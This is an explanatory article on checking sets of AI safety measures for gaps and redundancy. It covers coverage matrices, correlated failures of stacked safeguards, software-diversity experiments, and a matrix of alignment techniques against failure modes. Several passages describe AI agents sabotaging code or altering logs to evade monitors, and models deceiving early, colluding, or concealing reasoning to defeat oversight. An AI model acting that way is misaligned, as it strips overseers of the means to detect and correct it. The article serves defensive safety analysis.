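# Portfolio analysis of AI safety measures: checking safeguards against threat scenarios for gaps and redundancy

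## What it means to check a set of AI safety measures against threat scenarios

Companies that build advanced AI systems rely on many safety measures. They test models before release, filter their outputs, monitor how people use them, study their inner workings and secure the model files. A portfolio analysis checks these measures together against specific ways harm could occur. The aim is to find harms that no measure addresses, measures that duplicate each other and measures that interfere with each other, so that a developer, evaluator or funder can decide what to add or drop.

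A threat scenario is a chain of events leading from a source of danger to a harm, with the actor, steps and setting specified. "AI-enabled terrorism" is too vague to count as one. A safety measure is anything that detects a scenario or makes it less likely or less harmful. A safeguard is a safety measure that acts on a running system, such as a filter on a chatbot's replies. A portfolio is all the safety measures that an organisation or a field relies on at one time.

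### A small invented example

Imagine a developer that sells access to a chatbot and also uses its own models for internal work. It worries about three scenarios:

- A novice asks the public chatbot for help with a weapon and gets enough help to build it.
- A thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) and runs the model on other computers, with the same weapon in mind.
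- An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, acts against its operators by planting a flaw in the company's own code.

The developer has five measures. Capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as how much it would help a novice with dangerous biology. Output classifiers are separate programs that read the chatbot's replies and block those with weapons content. Activity monitoring scans records of user requests and of agents' actions on the company's computers, and raises an alarm at suspicious patterns. Interpretability audits examine the calculations inside a model for signs of trouble, such as a concealed goal. Weight security consists of the locks, access rules and network limits that keep the weights from leaving the building.

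A coverage matrix is a table of safety measures against threat scenarios, with each cell showing how a measure bears on a scenario. "Prevents" means that the measure can break the scenario's chain of events by itself, and "detects" means that it can reveal the chain while it is under way. "Informs a decision" means that the measure produces knowledge somebody could act on. "Nothing" means that it has no bearing on the scenario.

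| Measure | Novice on the public service | Thief with the weights | Internal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | informs a decision | informs a decision | informs a decision |
| Output classifiers | prevents | nothing | nothing |
| Activity monitoring | detects | nothing | detects |
| Interpretability audits | nothing | nothing | informs a decision |
| Weight security | nothing | prevents | nothing |

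Capability evaluations appear in every column, but they provide no protection on their own, so counting filled cells would wrongly rank them as the best measure. Testing a model and finding that it is good at weapons design doesn't change that ability. Protection comes from what the company does next, such as holding back the release or adding a classifier. The same is true of an audit that finds a concealed goal.

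Developers can decide on that next step in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes "if-then commitments", under which developers put specific safeguards in place when a model reaches a predefined level of capability. An evaluation is much more useful when it is tied to such a commitment. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) reviewed the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July. They found that the commitments said a lot about testing but did not explicitly tie test results to decisions about deployment. If-then commitments have since become common in developers' safety policies, though outside checks on whether companies keep them remain limited.

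Detection has a similar weakness. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), an alarm has to bring in an authority that can act in time. In the example, monitoring is the only safeguard against the internal agent, and no entry in that column is marked "prevents". If the agent starts on Friday evening and nobody reads the alarm until Monday, the monitoring cell offers no more protection than an empty one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, was addressing a real imbalance of this sort when it advised Anthropic, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection.

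The thief's column is the most worrying because only one of the five measures, security, protects against the thief. Output classifiers and activity monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't work when the thief runs the model somewhere else. Evaluations may have persuaded the company to improve its security, but they don't directly stop a thief. The company has therefore ended up, without choosing to, with what Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call the "unitary model", in which safety depends on a single, extremely dependable technique. They argue that no known technique is dependable enough.

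Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and stolen weights keep that training. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that a small amount of further training can undo it. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it, but much of that material is useful for vaccines and other legitimate science, and a user can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. Controls outside the company, such as limits on the sale of biological reagents, would work against both the novice and the thief. Without a measure of this kind, every step after the theft is a coverage gap, meaning a scenario, or a step or setting within one, where no working measure applies.

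### The steps of an analysis

The invented matrix was easy to fill in because its entries needed no proof. A real analysis takes more work, and the steps go roughly in this order.

1. Define the scenarios. Details matter: if the internal agent tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer, weight security would move from "nothing" to "prevents" in that column. Developers do not always publish this groundwork. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 0% for published risk models, on the ground that its policy mentions "mapping" risks in general but offers no evidence of a model for any of them. Omissions also carry forward. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), one matrix sets the minimum scope of a quarterly attack exercise and also the limits of the risk that managers formally accept, so a threat missing from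 the matrix is missing from both.

2. List the measures and the settings where each one runs. Published safety policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* summarises them, combine evaluations, information security and deployment safeguards, but a measure's name does not reveal where it operates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, use by staff and release to the public. The company leans on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring during research, and more on alignment and system-level controls as a model gains wider access. A measure that runs in only one of these settings should get credit only there.

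3. Fill the cells, with the evidence for each entry and the measure's main failure modes. A failure mode is a condition under which a measure has a real chance of not working. For evaluations, one is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, since a model that behaves well only under test will pass.

4. Find the gaps. This means reading down each column for scenarios with no "prevents" or "detects", and then following each chain step by step, because a column can look covered while its later steps are bare.

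5. Test whether overlapping measures fail separately. Redundancy means that two or more measures can stop the same scenario, and it helps only so far as they fail in different cases. The classifier and the monitor both cover the novice. If both run on the same underlying language model, a disguised request that fools one may well fool the other. The quantity to measure is the joint miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that every safeguard in a stack lets through, where a stack is several safeguards on the same input or action. Multiplying the individual miss rates gives the right figure only if the failures are independent.

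6. Look for conflicts. Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that certain kinds of training may give a model an incentive to conceal that reasoning, which would lower its monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A measure that improves one row can therefore damage another.

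7. Choose. What counts is a measure's marginal contribution, the risk it removes when added to those already in place, set against its safety tax, the cost in money, speed or performance. A second output classifier may be excellent and still do less for the invented company than slightly better locks. Whatever risk remains with all measures in place is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

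8. Set a date or an event for review. A new model, a new tool for an agent or a successful attack can each change a cell overnight.

Step 5 is the easiest to skip, because two safeguards look like more protection than one. Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or condition disables several measures at once.

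### Where the approach comes from

Defence in depth, an old principle in nuclear engineering, uses several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The best-known image of it comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the mistakes and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers built into the system and that can lie dormant for years.

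*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison to cheese a few years later. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the model to AI safety, listing safety culture, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), anomaly detection, information security and transparency as possible slices.

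*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* also describes the metaphor as one of randomness rather than deliberate action. This is a little unfair to Reason, who wrote that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and used the example of Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another. But the objection matters for AI because an adaptive adversary, an attacker who adjusts to the safeguards in place, does not depend on holes lining up by chance. *Unsafe at any AUC* also favours removing a hazard over guarding against it, an option that is easy to miss in a table of safeguards. If the invented company's agent had no permission to change critical code, that part of the scenario would need no monitor.

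The cheese shows why layers help without showing which layers to have. Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, borrowed three ways of looking for gaps from cybersecurity:

- By function: list the kinds of work that any organisation must do to manage risk, and see which are missing. This picks up general needs such as good governance, but makes it hard to tell which threats have cover.
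- By life-cycle stage: go from design through training and release to operation, and check what happens at each point. This draws attention to early work, but can miss activities that belong to no single stage.
- By threat: collect the methods that attackers use and match defences to them. This is the closest to a coverage matrix, but it leaves out accidents and slow social effects.

They treat this search for breadth as a prerequisite to depth, since an organisation must know where its defences are thin before deciding where to double them. When they tried the approach on the White House commitments, the functional review found plenty about identifying and measuring risks but little about managing them. The life-cycle review found most of the activity late in development. They did not attempt the threat-based review because the resources for it were too limited. Some of those limits remain.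 Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) observes that MITRE ATLAS, a leading catalogue of attacks on AI systems, still relies on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios and does not prescribe controls. In a 2020 survey that Ee and colleagues cite, only 57% of respondents found ATLAS's older counterpart for ordinary computer systems useful for locating gaps in their security tools.

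AI developers now accept, at least in principle, that they have to examine measures together. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers evaluate mitigations "both individually and as integrated systems". Testing a classifier alone reveals its weaknesses early, while testing the whole arrangement can expose vulnerabilities that arise between parts that each work correctly. The Forum's report mostly describes what developers "may" do, so it is better evidence that the method is accepted than of how often anyone uses it. The report also leaves out organisational security. A matrix built from its categories alone would therefore lack the weight-security row, which was the invented company's only protection against the thief.

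Several kinds of evidence can help fill in a real matrix. Probability theory shows how much an extra layer reduces risk if failures are independent, and how much less if they are not. Expert-judged matrices, such as Dung and Mai's, suggest which techniques share a weakness. Surveys, inventories and counts of research papers show what specialists favour and where effort goes, but not what works. Scenario models with probabilities can compare measures under a budget if the numbers put into them are reasonable. Experiments can measure whether particular safeguards miss the same cases, or whether one weakens another. Developers' risk reports set out what a company believes protects it in each scenario, and outside reviewers can test that belief. Real incidents show which measures worked when a whole set was in place.

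## How the chance of joint failure is calculated

Suppose two safeguards check the same requests and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If they fail independently, meaning that one is no more likely to miss a request because the other has missed it, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the dangerous requests. A third safeguard like these brings this down to 0.1%. Ten would all miss the same dangerous request only once in ten billion.

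This multiplication is a large part of the case for stacking safeguards. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the safeguards fail independently is doubtful, and it is very hard to check at the tiny miss rates that multiplication produces. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on backup software by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), a tester has to see about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. For less than once in 10,000, it takes about 46,000. At that rate, a claim of one in ten billion would need about 46 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for software that has to be this reliable.

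### Correlation between two safeguards

For two safeguards on the same input, the exact joint miss rate is

p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

where p1 and p2 are the individual miss rates and φ (phi) is the correlation between the misses. If the misses are independent, φ is 0 and only the multiplication is left. If both safeguards miss exactly the same cases, φ is 1.

With both miss rates at 0.1, p1·p2 is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. If φ is 0.43, the correction is 0.43 × 0.09, or 0.0387. The joint miss rate is then 0.0487, or about 4.9%, nearly five times the 1% expected if the safeguards failed independently. The added safeguard catches 90% of all dangerous requests but only about half of those that get past the other one.

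*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about AI models that write software and other models that check it, proposes measuring this ratio directly by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. A result of 1 means independence, and the example above gives 4.9. To find the ratio, or φ, a developer has to run all the safeguards on the same dangerous test cases and record which cases each one misses. Miss rates from separate tests aren't enough, however accurate they are. Researchers have begun making these measurements for AI safeguards.

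A low φ can be misleading when one safeguard is much better than the other. If one misses 10% of cases and the other 1%, φ cannot exceed about 0.30, and at that value the weaker safeguard catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Someone who read 0.30 as "mostly independent" would wrongly conclude that the weaker safeguard adds protection.

The formula also covers only two safeguards at a time. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of cases and φ is 0.43 for every pair. All three could still miss anywhere from zero to 4.9% of cases together, depending on how often the third safeguard misses the cases that the other two both miss. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) similarly doubted the use of a single correlation figure for backup programs, since the chance that they fail together probably varies from one input to the next.

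### Shared causes and the beta factor

Engineers who work with hazardous equipment often use a simpler model of common-cause failure, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest are independent. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading work on common-cause failure and date its first guideline to 1975.

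If each layer has a miss rate of 0.1 and β is 0.1, the shared part of the miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the independent part is 9%. The joint miss rate for two layers is then 1% plus 9% of 9%, or about 1.8%. For three layers, it is about 1.07%. Adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring the joint miss rate below 1%, because the shared cause makes them all fail together.

The developer can lower this floor by making the shared cause rarer, or by adding a layer that the cause does not affect. Either way somebody has to know what the layers have in common. In a power plant the usual suspects are design, hardware, installation, maintenance and physical surroundings. Ghanem offers a list for AI systems:

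- overlapping training data
- a common ancestor model
- the same vendor's training procedure
- the same tools and prompts
- the same method of checking
- the same standard to check against

On this view, adding a second model from a different company removes the shared vendor, but the two models may still have most of their training data in common. A conventional program that analyses code by fixed rules has much less in common with a language model, but it helps only with the kinds of fault its rules cover.

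The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes a shared cause disables every layer or none, when a real one might disable two out of five. The floor is also only as accurate as the estimate of β. For the pair with φ at 0.43, the fitted β is about 0.46, which would put the floor at 4.6% instead of 1%. If a developer picks β by judgement, the floor is a judgement too, but even a rough guess is better than plain multiplication, which assumes β is zero.

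### Why hard cases create correlation

Safeguards that share no parts can still fail together, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the dangerous requests are blatant and each safeguard misses 2% of them, while the other half are disguised and each safeguard misses 18%. Each safeguard then misses 10% of dangerous requests on average. If the two safeguards fail independently on each request, they both miss 0.04% of the blatant requests and 3.24% of the disguised ones. The average joint miss rate is therefore 1.64%, higher than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two average miss rates.

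Two safeguards miss the same request more often than independence predicts because nine out of ten requests that get past one safeguard are disguised, and the other safeguard is also bad at catching disguised requests. The gap widens as layers are added. Ten such safeguards would all miss about one request in 56 million, nearly 180 times as many as independence predicts. The gap also widens if the difficulty is concentrated in fewer requests. If each safeguard misses 5% of the easiest 90% of requests and 55% of the hardest 10%, its average miss rate is still 10%, but the joint miss rate of two safeguards rises to 3.25%.

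Eckhardt and Lee proved the general result for programs that different people write separately to do the same job. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all such programs that would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much it differs between inputs, plus the square of its average. In the example with 2% and 18%, the variance is 0.0064 and the square is 0.01. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that practically every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. It can also be untrue of good safeguards, because difficulty can vary a lot even when its average is low.

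They also worked out how this affects a system that takes the majority answer of several programs. In a made-up but plausible population, where an average program failed on 0.02% of inputs, five programs would cut the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent. Under their model, the cut was only about two orders of magnitude, and getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs instead of five. Majority voting can even make matters worse. If 60% of programs fail on some input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. A stack in which any one safeguard can block a request doesn't have this problem, because an extra layer never adds misses.

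These figures all depend on the mix of requests. An adaptive adversary who has found out which requests are hard will send only those, which about doubles the joint miss rate in the first example, to 3.24%. The joint miss rate a developer measures on ordinary traffic, or on a test set with many easy cases, can therefore be far too low for a determined attacker.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives a more hopeful version of the model, in which programs are written by different methods and each method has its own hard cases. The chance of joint failure then depends on the covariance, which measures whether the cases that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, and which can be negative. Suppose the second safeguard has the opposite pattern to the first, missing 18% of blatant requests and 2% of disguised ones.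 Together the two miss 0.36% of each kind, less than they would if their failures were independent. The second safeguard might be a monitor that ignores the wording of requests and looks at how an account behaves over several weeks.

Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody can currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They still think it is worth using different methods, because if two methods are equally good, a mixed pair can be expected to do at least as well as a pair from one method. But if the second method is much less reliable, the mixed pair can do worse than using the better method twice, even when the two methods are very different.

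### Experiments with independently written programs

The classic test of independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and compares the results. Swedish railways used two versions to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and the lights turned red if the versions disagreed. Supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes.

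*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs, nine written by students at a university in Virginia and 18 by students at one in California. All the students worked from the same description of a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

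Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Sharing a teacher or classroom didn't explain these joint failures, because the common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities. Several students had made the same subtle errors of geometry or numerical calculation, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such shared errors when some parts of the job are hard for everyone.

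The result annoyed supporters of the method, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of its inventors, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 test cases were far too few, and that the task was small. They also said that a more disciplined UCLA experiment had turned up only one identical pair among the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted.

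Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults in the code, while independence concerns failures, and quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested independence. They added that its 64-page specification had dictated so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. This is one side's account of a bitter argument, though that side has more data. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also supports their account. It used methods close to UCLA's and included one of the critics on its team, and according to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted independence.

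Backup programs still lowered the average failure rate in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, it fell from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% for groups of three with majority voting. In NASA's, it fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the 1986 groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 different models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases required for entry. On one million further cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these cases, compared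 with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

The excess of 3.7 times is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986, but some of the agents' programs overlapped more completely than any of the students' did. Among pairs of programs by different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 out of 158 had a φ of exactly 1, meaning that they failed on the same inputs. No two student programs can have done this, since no two of those that failed did so the same number of times. A different vendor or programming language would look like diversity on a list of safeguards, but it often made no difference here. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

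Majority voting helped here too. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for voting, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two sound partners would outvote it. Some groups still failed on 419 cases. Voting protects well against one poor component but does little about a mistake that most components share.

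Both experiments used the same missile problem, so they don't show how large the excess would be elsewhere. A program that computes launch decisions also differs from a safeguard that looks for dangerous requests. Still, two layers are usually called independent because they have separate teams, vendors and languages, and such separation was not enough to make failures independent in the one task where researchers have tested this with both people and AI agents. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who claims that two safeguards fail independently.

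### What extra layers cost

Every layer that can block a request will sometimes block a harmless one. If seven layers each have a 1% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, a harmless request passes all of them with probability 0.99^7, or about 93.2%. Together, the layers therefore block about 6.8% of harmless requests, or about 68,000 a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests daily.

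The table combines this with the beta-factor example, in which each layer misses 10% of dangerous cases and β is 0.1.

| Layers | Dangerous cases missed, if independent | Dangerous cases missed, with β = 0.1 | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.00% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 9.6% |

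If the misses share a cause, going from three layers to seven lowers the chance of joint failure only from 1.07% to 1.00%, while more than doubling the number of harmless requests stopped. The extra layers would look well worth adding if the misses were independent. Layers that tend to raise false alarms about the same harmless requests stop fewer of them in total, so the 6.8% estimate of harmless requests stopped would be too high for seven near-identical layers, but such layers are also the least likely to catch each other's misses.

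A developer can reduce false alarms by blocking a request only when at least two of the seven layers flag it. If the layers are independent, the share of harmless requests blocked drops to 0.2%, but the joint miss rate rises about 64-fold, from one in ten million to one in 156,000. That may be acceptable for requests that can do little harm but not for those involving weapons. Alternatively, a single alarm can trigger a closer look instead of a refusal. The safety tax is then reviewers' time, and the protection depends on whether they keep up.

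### Layers that depend on one part

The simplest reason for several safeguards to fail together is that they rely on the same part. Suppose the invented company from the earlier matrix runs three monitors over its internal agents, and all three read the same activity log. In 2% of dangerous cases, the log lacks the relevant entry, so all three monitors miss the action. In the other 98%, each monitor independently misses 10% of dangerous actions, so all three miss 0.1%. The joint miss rate is then 2% plus 0.1% of 98%, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times what it would be if the log were complete. Adding ten more monitors that read the same log would still leave the rate at about 2%.

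The 2% is also an estimate for accidents. If the agent can alter the log, the figure could be close to 100% in a scenario where it tries to hide something. A coverage matrix with three cells marked "detects" would then contain at most one working safeguard, the log's own protection.

A shared credential has the same effect. If one administrator's account can turn off the output classifier, the monitors and the limits on access to the weights, an intruder needs only that account to disable all three. A shared shutdown control is similar. Several monitors may detect trouble separately, but if they all depend on one control to stop the system, none of them can stop it when that control fails. Knight and Leveson mention a physical example, an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

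To find such parts, the analyst can list everything each safeguard needs to work, including data, accounts, software, network connections and people, and look for items that appear on more than one list. The analyst then checks whether the actor in each scenario could reach those items. At the invented company, the cheapest improvement would probably be to have one monitor keep its own records on a machine that the agents cannot reach, which would help more than adding a fourth monitor that relies on the old log.

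People belong on these lists as well. Ghanem notes that a human reviewer who reads an AI monitor's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the monitor. The reviewer will tend to pass what the monitor has passed, even though the two seem like very different layers. Showing the verdict only after the reviewer has decided takes very little effort and keeps the two judgements separate.

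## Expert-judged matrices of techniques and failure conditions

Measuring how often safeguards fail together requires working safeguards and dangerous cases to test them on. Neither exists yet for many of the methods that researchers hope will keep far more capable AI systems safe. Researchers can still reason about which conditions would make each method fail, and check whether different methods share those conditions.

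*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* does this for alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training an AI system to do what people intend without causing harm. The philosopher Leonard Dung and the machine-learning researcher Florian Mai released it in October 2025, and the version in the July 2026 conference proceedings has the same matrix. They knew of no earlier study that addressed the question directly.

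### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The techniques come from four currently influential families: learning from feedback, supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, working on a model's internals, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they like more common.
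- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does the rating, following rules that people wrote.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better at the task than the supervisor.
- AI debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. This assumes that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood.
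- Representation engineering: researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, with its uncertainty stated, but pursues no goals in the world.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

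Dung and Mai then chose seven general failure modes, which are conditions that could undermine very different kinds of techniques. They left out conditions that threaten only one narrow family of techniques, such as falsehoods being as easy to argue for as truths, which would mainly be a problem for debate.

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, usually in performance.
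- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- Early deception: models start pretending to share human goals early in their training.
- Collusion: AI systems conspire to defeat techniques in which one system checks or trains another.
- Emergent misalignment: further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
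- Hard checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but carries the wrong lesson into new situations.

In the matrix below, "fails" means there is a real chance the technique won't provide safety under that condition, and "holds" means the condition poses no special threat to it.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Dangerous generalisation |
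|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| AI debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
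| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The clearest result is in the top three rows, where RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical entries and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A company that used all three would still face five failure conditions under which none of them works. Dung and Mai's explanation is that all three are cheap because they fit into the standard process of training a model on a huge amount of text and then adjusting it, so they inherit that process's weaknesses. All three also need someone or something that can tell good outputs from bad ones. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk.

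"Holds" means only that the failure condition doesn't undermine the technique. Representation engineering holds against collusion because it doesn't use a second AI that the model could conspire with, but it might not detect a conspiracy between two AIs elsewhere in the company.

### The reasoning behind the contested cells

RLHF and RLAIF get different verdicts on collusion because in RLAIF an AI rates another AI's answers and could collude with it. In RLHF the feedback comes from people, usually enough of them that no small group has much influence. The verdict slightly overstates RLHF's resistance to collusion, since developers normally train a separate model on the human ratings and use it to score answers.

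Debate fails under capability jumps, even though it is meant for AIs that are smarter than their supervisors, because it depends on a human judge. Gorillas could not reliably judge a debate between people, whatever its format, and Dung and Mai think that people would be in the same position at some level of AI capability.

Representation engineering fails under early deception but holds up under emergent misalignment, although both involve bad tendencies inside a model. Researchers apply the technique after a model has acquired its abilities, and by then a model that learned to deceive early may be able to evade it. There is some evidence that the technique can work against emergent misalignment. Earlier experiments traced the misbehaviour to internal patterns associated with "evil" personas, which are the kind of pattern representation engineering is designed to find and change.

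Scientist AI is rated "unclear" on capability jumps. The design might be safe at every level of capability if an AI has to pursue goals to cause a catastrophe and can become very capable without pursuing any. But goals may emerge on their own in a sufficiently capable system. Even if the system has no goals, people could misuse it, or a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate users into giving it more tools.

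These reasons vary in strength. Experiments support some of the cells on emergent misalignment, while the gorilla argument is an analogy. The RLAIF cell on emergent misalignment is an inference from similarity, because the main experiments used OpenAI models and outsiders don't know whether OpenAI had trained them with AI feedback. The matrix marks all of these cells "fails", so anyone who reuses it should keep the reasons next to the entries.

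### Checking combinations for gaps

Dung and Mai see a large opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. Representation engineering holds under every failure condition except early deception and dangerous generalisation. Debate holds under early deception, but both techniques fail under dangerous generalisation. Only Scientist AI holds under that condition, so any combination that covers every condition must include it. The only pair that covers them all is Scientist AI and representation engineering.

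Representation engineering and Scientist AI together cover every failure condition only if developers use both. Scientist AI fails on the safety tax. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and they doubt that private companies will accept falling behind. A developer may well use representation engineering because its safety tax is low, but that gives the developer no reason to adopt Scientist AI as well. Without Scientist AI, representation engineering doesn't protect against early deception or dangerous generalisation.

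The safety tax differs from the other six conditions because it determines whether anyone uses the technique. Dung and Mai's example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. It would prevent a catastrophe if everyone followed it, but many developers would have strong reasons not to.

It is therefore better to cross out every technique whose safety tax the developer will not accept before looking for gaps. Scientist AI and iterated amplification would be the first to go, based on Dung and Mai's view of the tax. None of the five remaining techniques works under dangerous generalisation, and only debate works under early deception. If debate's safety tax also proves too high, early deception becomes a second gap.

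Checking one column at a time misses failures that arise when two conditions occur together. Early deception disables representation engineering, and collusion disables debate. Each condition alone leaves one of the two techniques working, but both fail if models deceive and collude. Both also fail when early deception coincides with capability jumps, emergent misalignment or hard checking. Deception and collusion are especially likely to coincide, since models that are hiding their goals have a reason to cooperate with each other. An analyst should therefore also check whether at least one technique in the set holds under each pair of conditions.

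### What a shared failure mode does not show

Two techniques marked "fails" in the same column might fail together. The marks don't give the probability of joint failure, which also depends on how often the condition arises and how often each technique then fails.

Suppose a condition arises in 10% of cases, and each of two techniques fails in half of those. Both fail in 2.5% of all cases if their failures are independent under the condition, and in 5% if they always fail together. If each technique instead fails in only one in 20 of the cases where the condition arises, and independently, both fail in 0.025% of all cases. The matrix would have the same two entries in all three situations, although the highest joint failure rate is 200 times the lowest. The correlation formula requires measured failure rates, which the matrix does not contain.

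There are also disagreements between the table and the text in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*:

- Iterated amplification holds against deception and collusion in the table. In the text, Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both, because its AIs can still reach superhuman ability.
- Scientist AI is unclear on capability jumps in the table, but the text calls them a failure mode.
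- Representation engineering is "low-cost" in one passage and has a "moderate safety tax" in another.
- Their discussion names early deception as the only weakness of representation engineering among those it compares with debate's. The table and the earlier text also have it failing on dangerous generalisation.

The last of these matters most for the gap check. If representation engineering held up against dangerous generalisation, it and debate would together cover every column, leaving no gap. The table is more believable here because, according to the earlier text, training with representation engineering may teach a model to deceive better rather than not to deceive.

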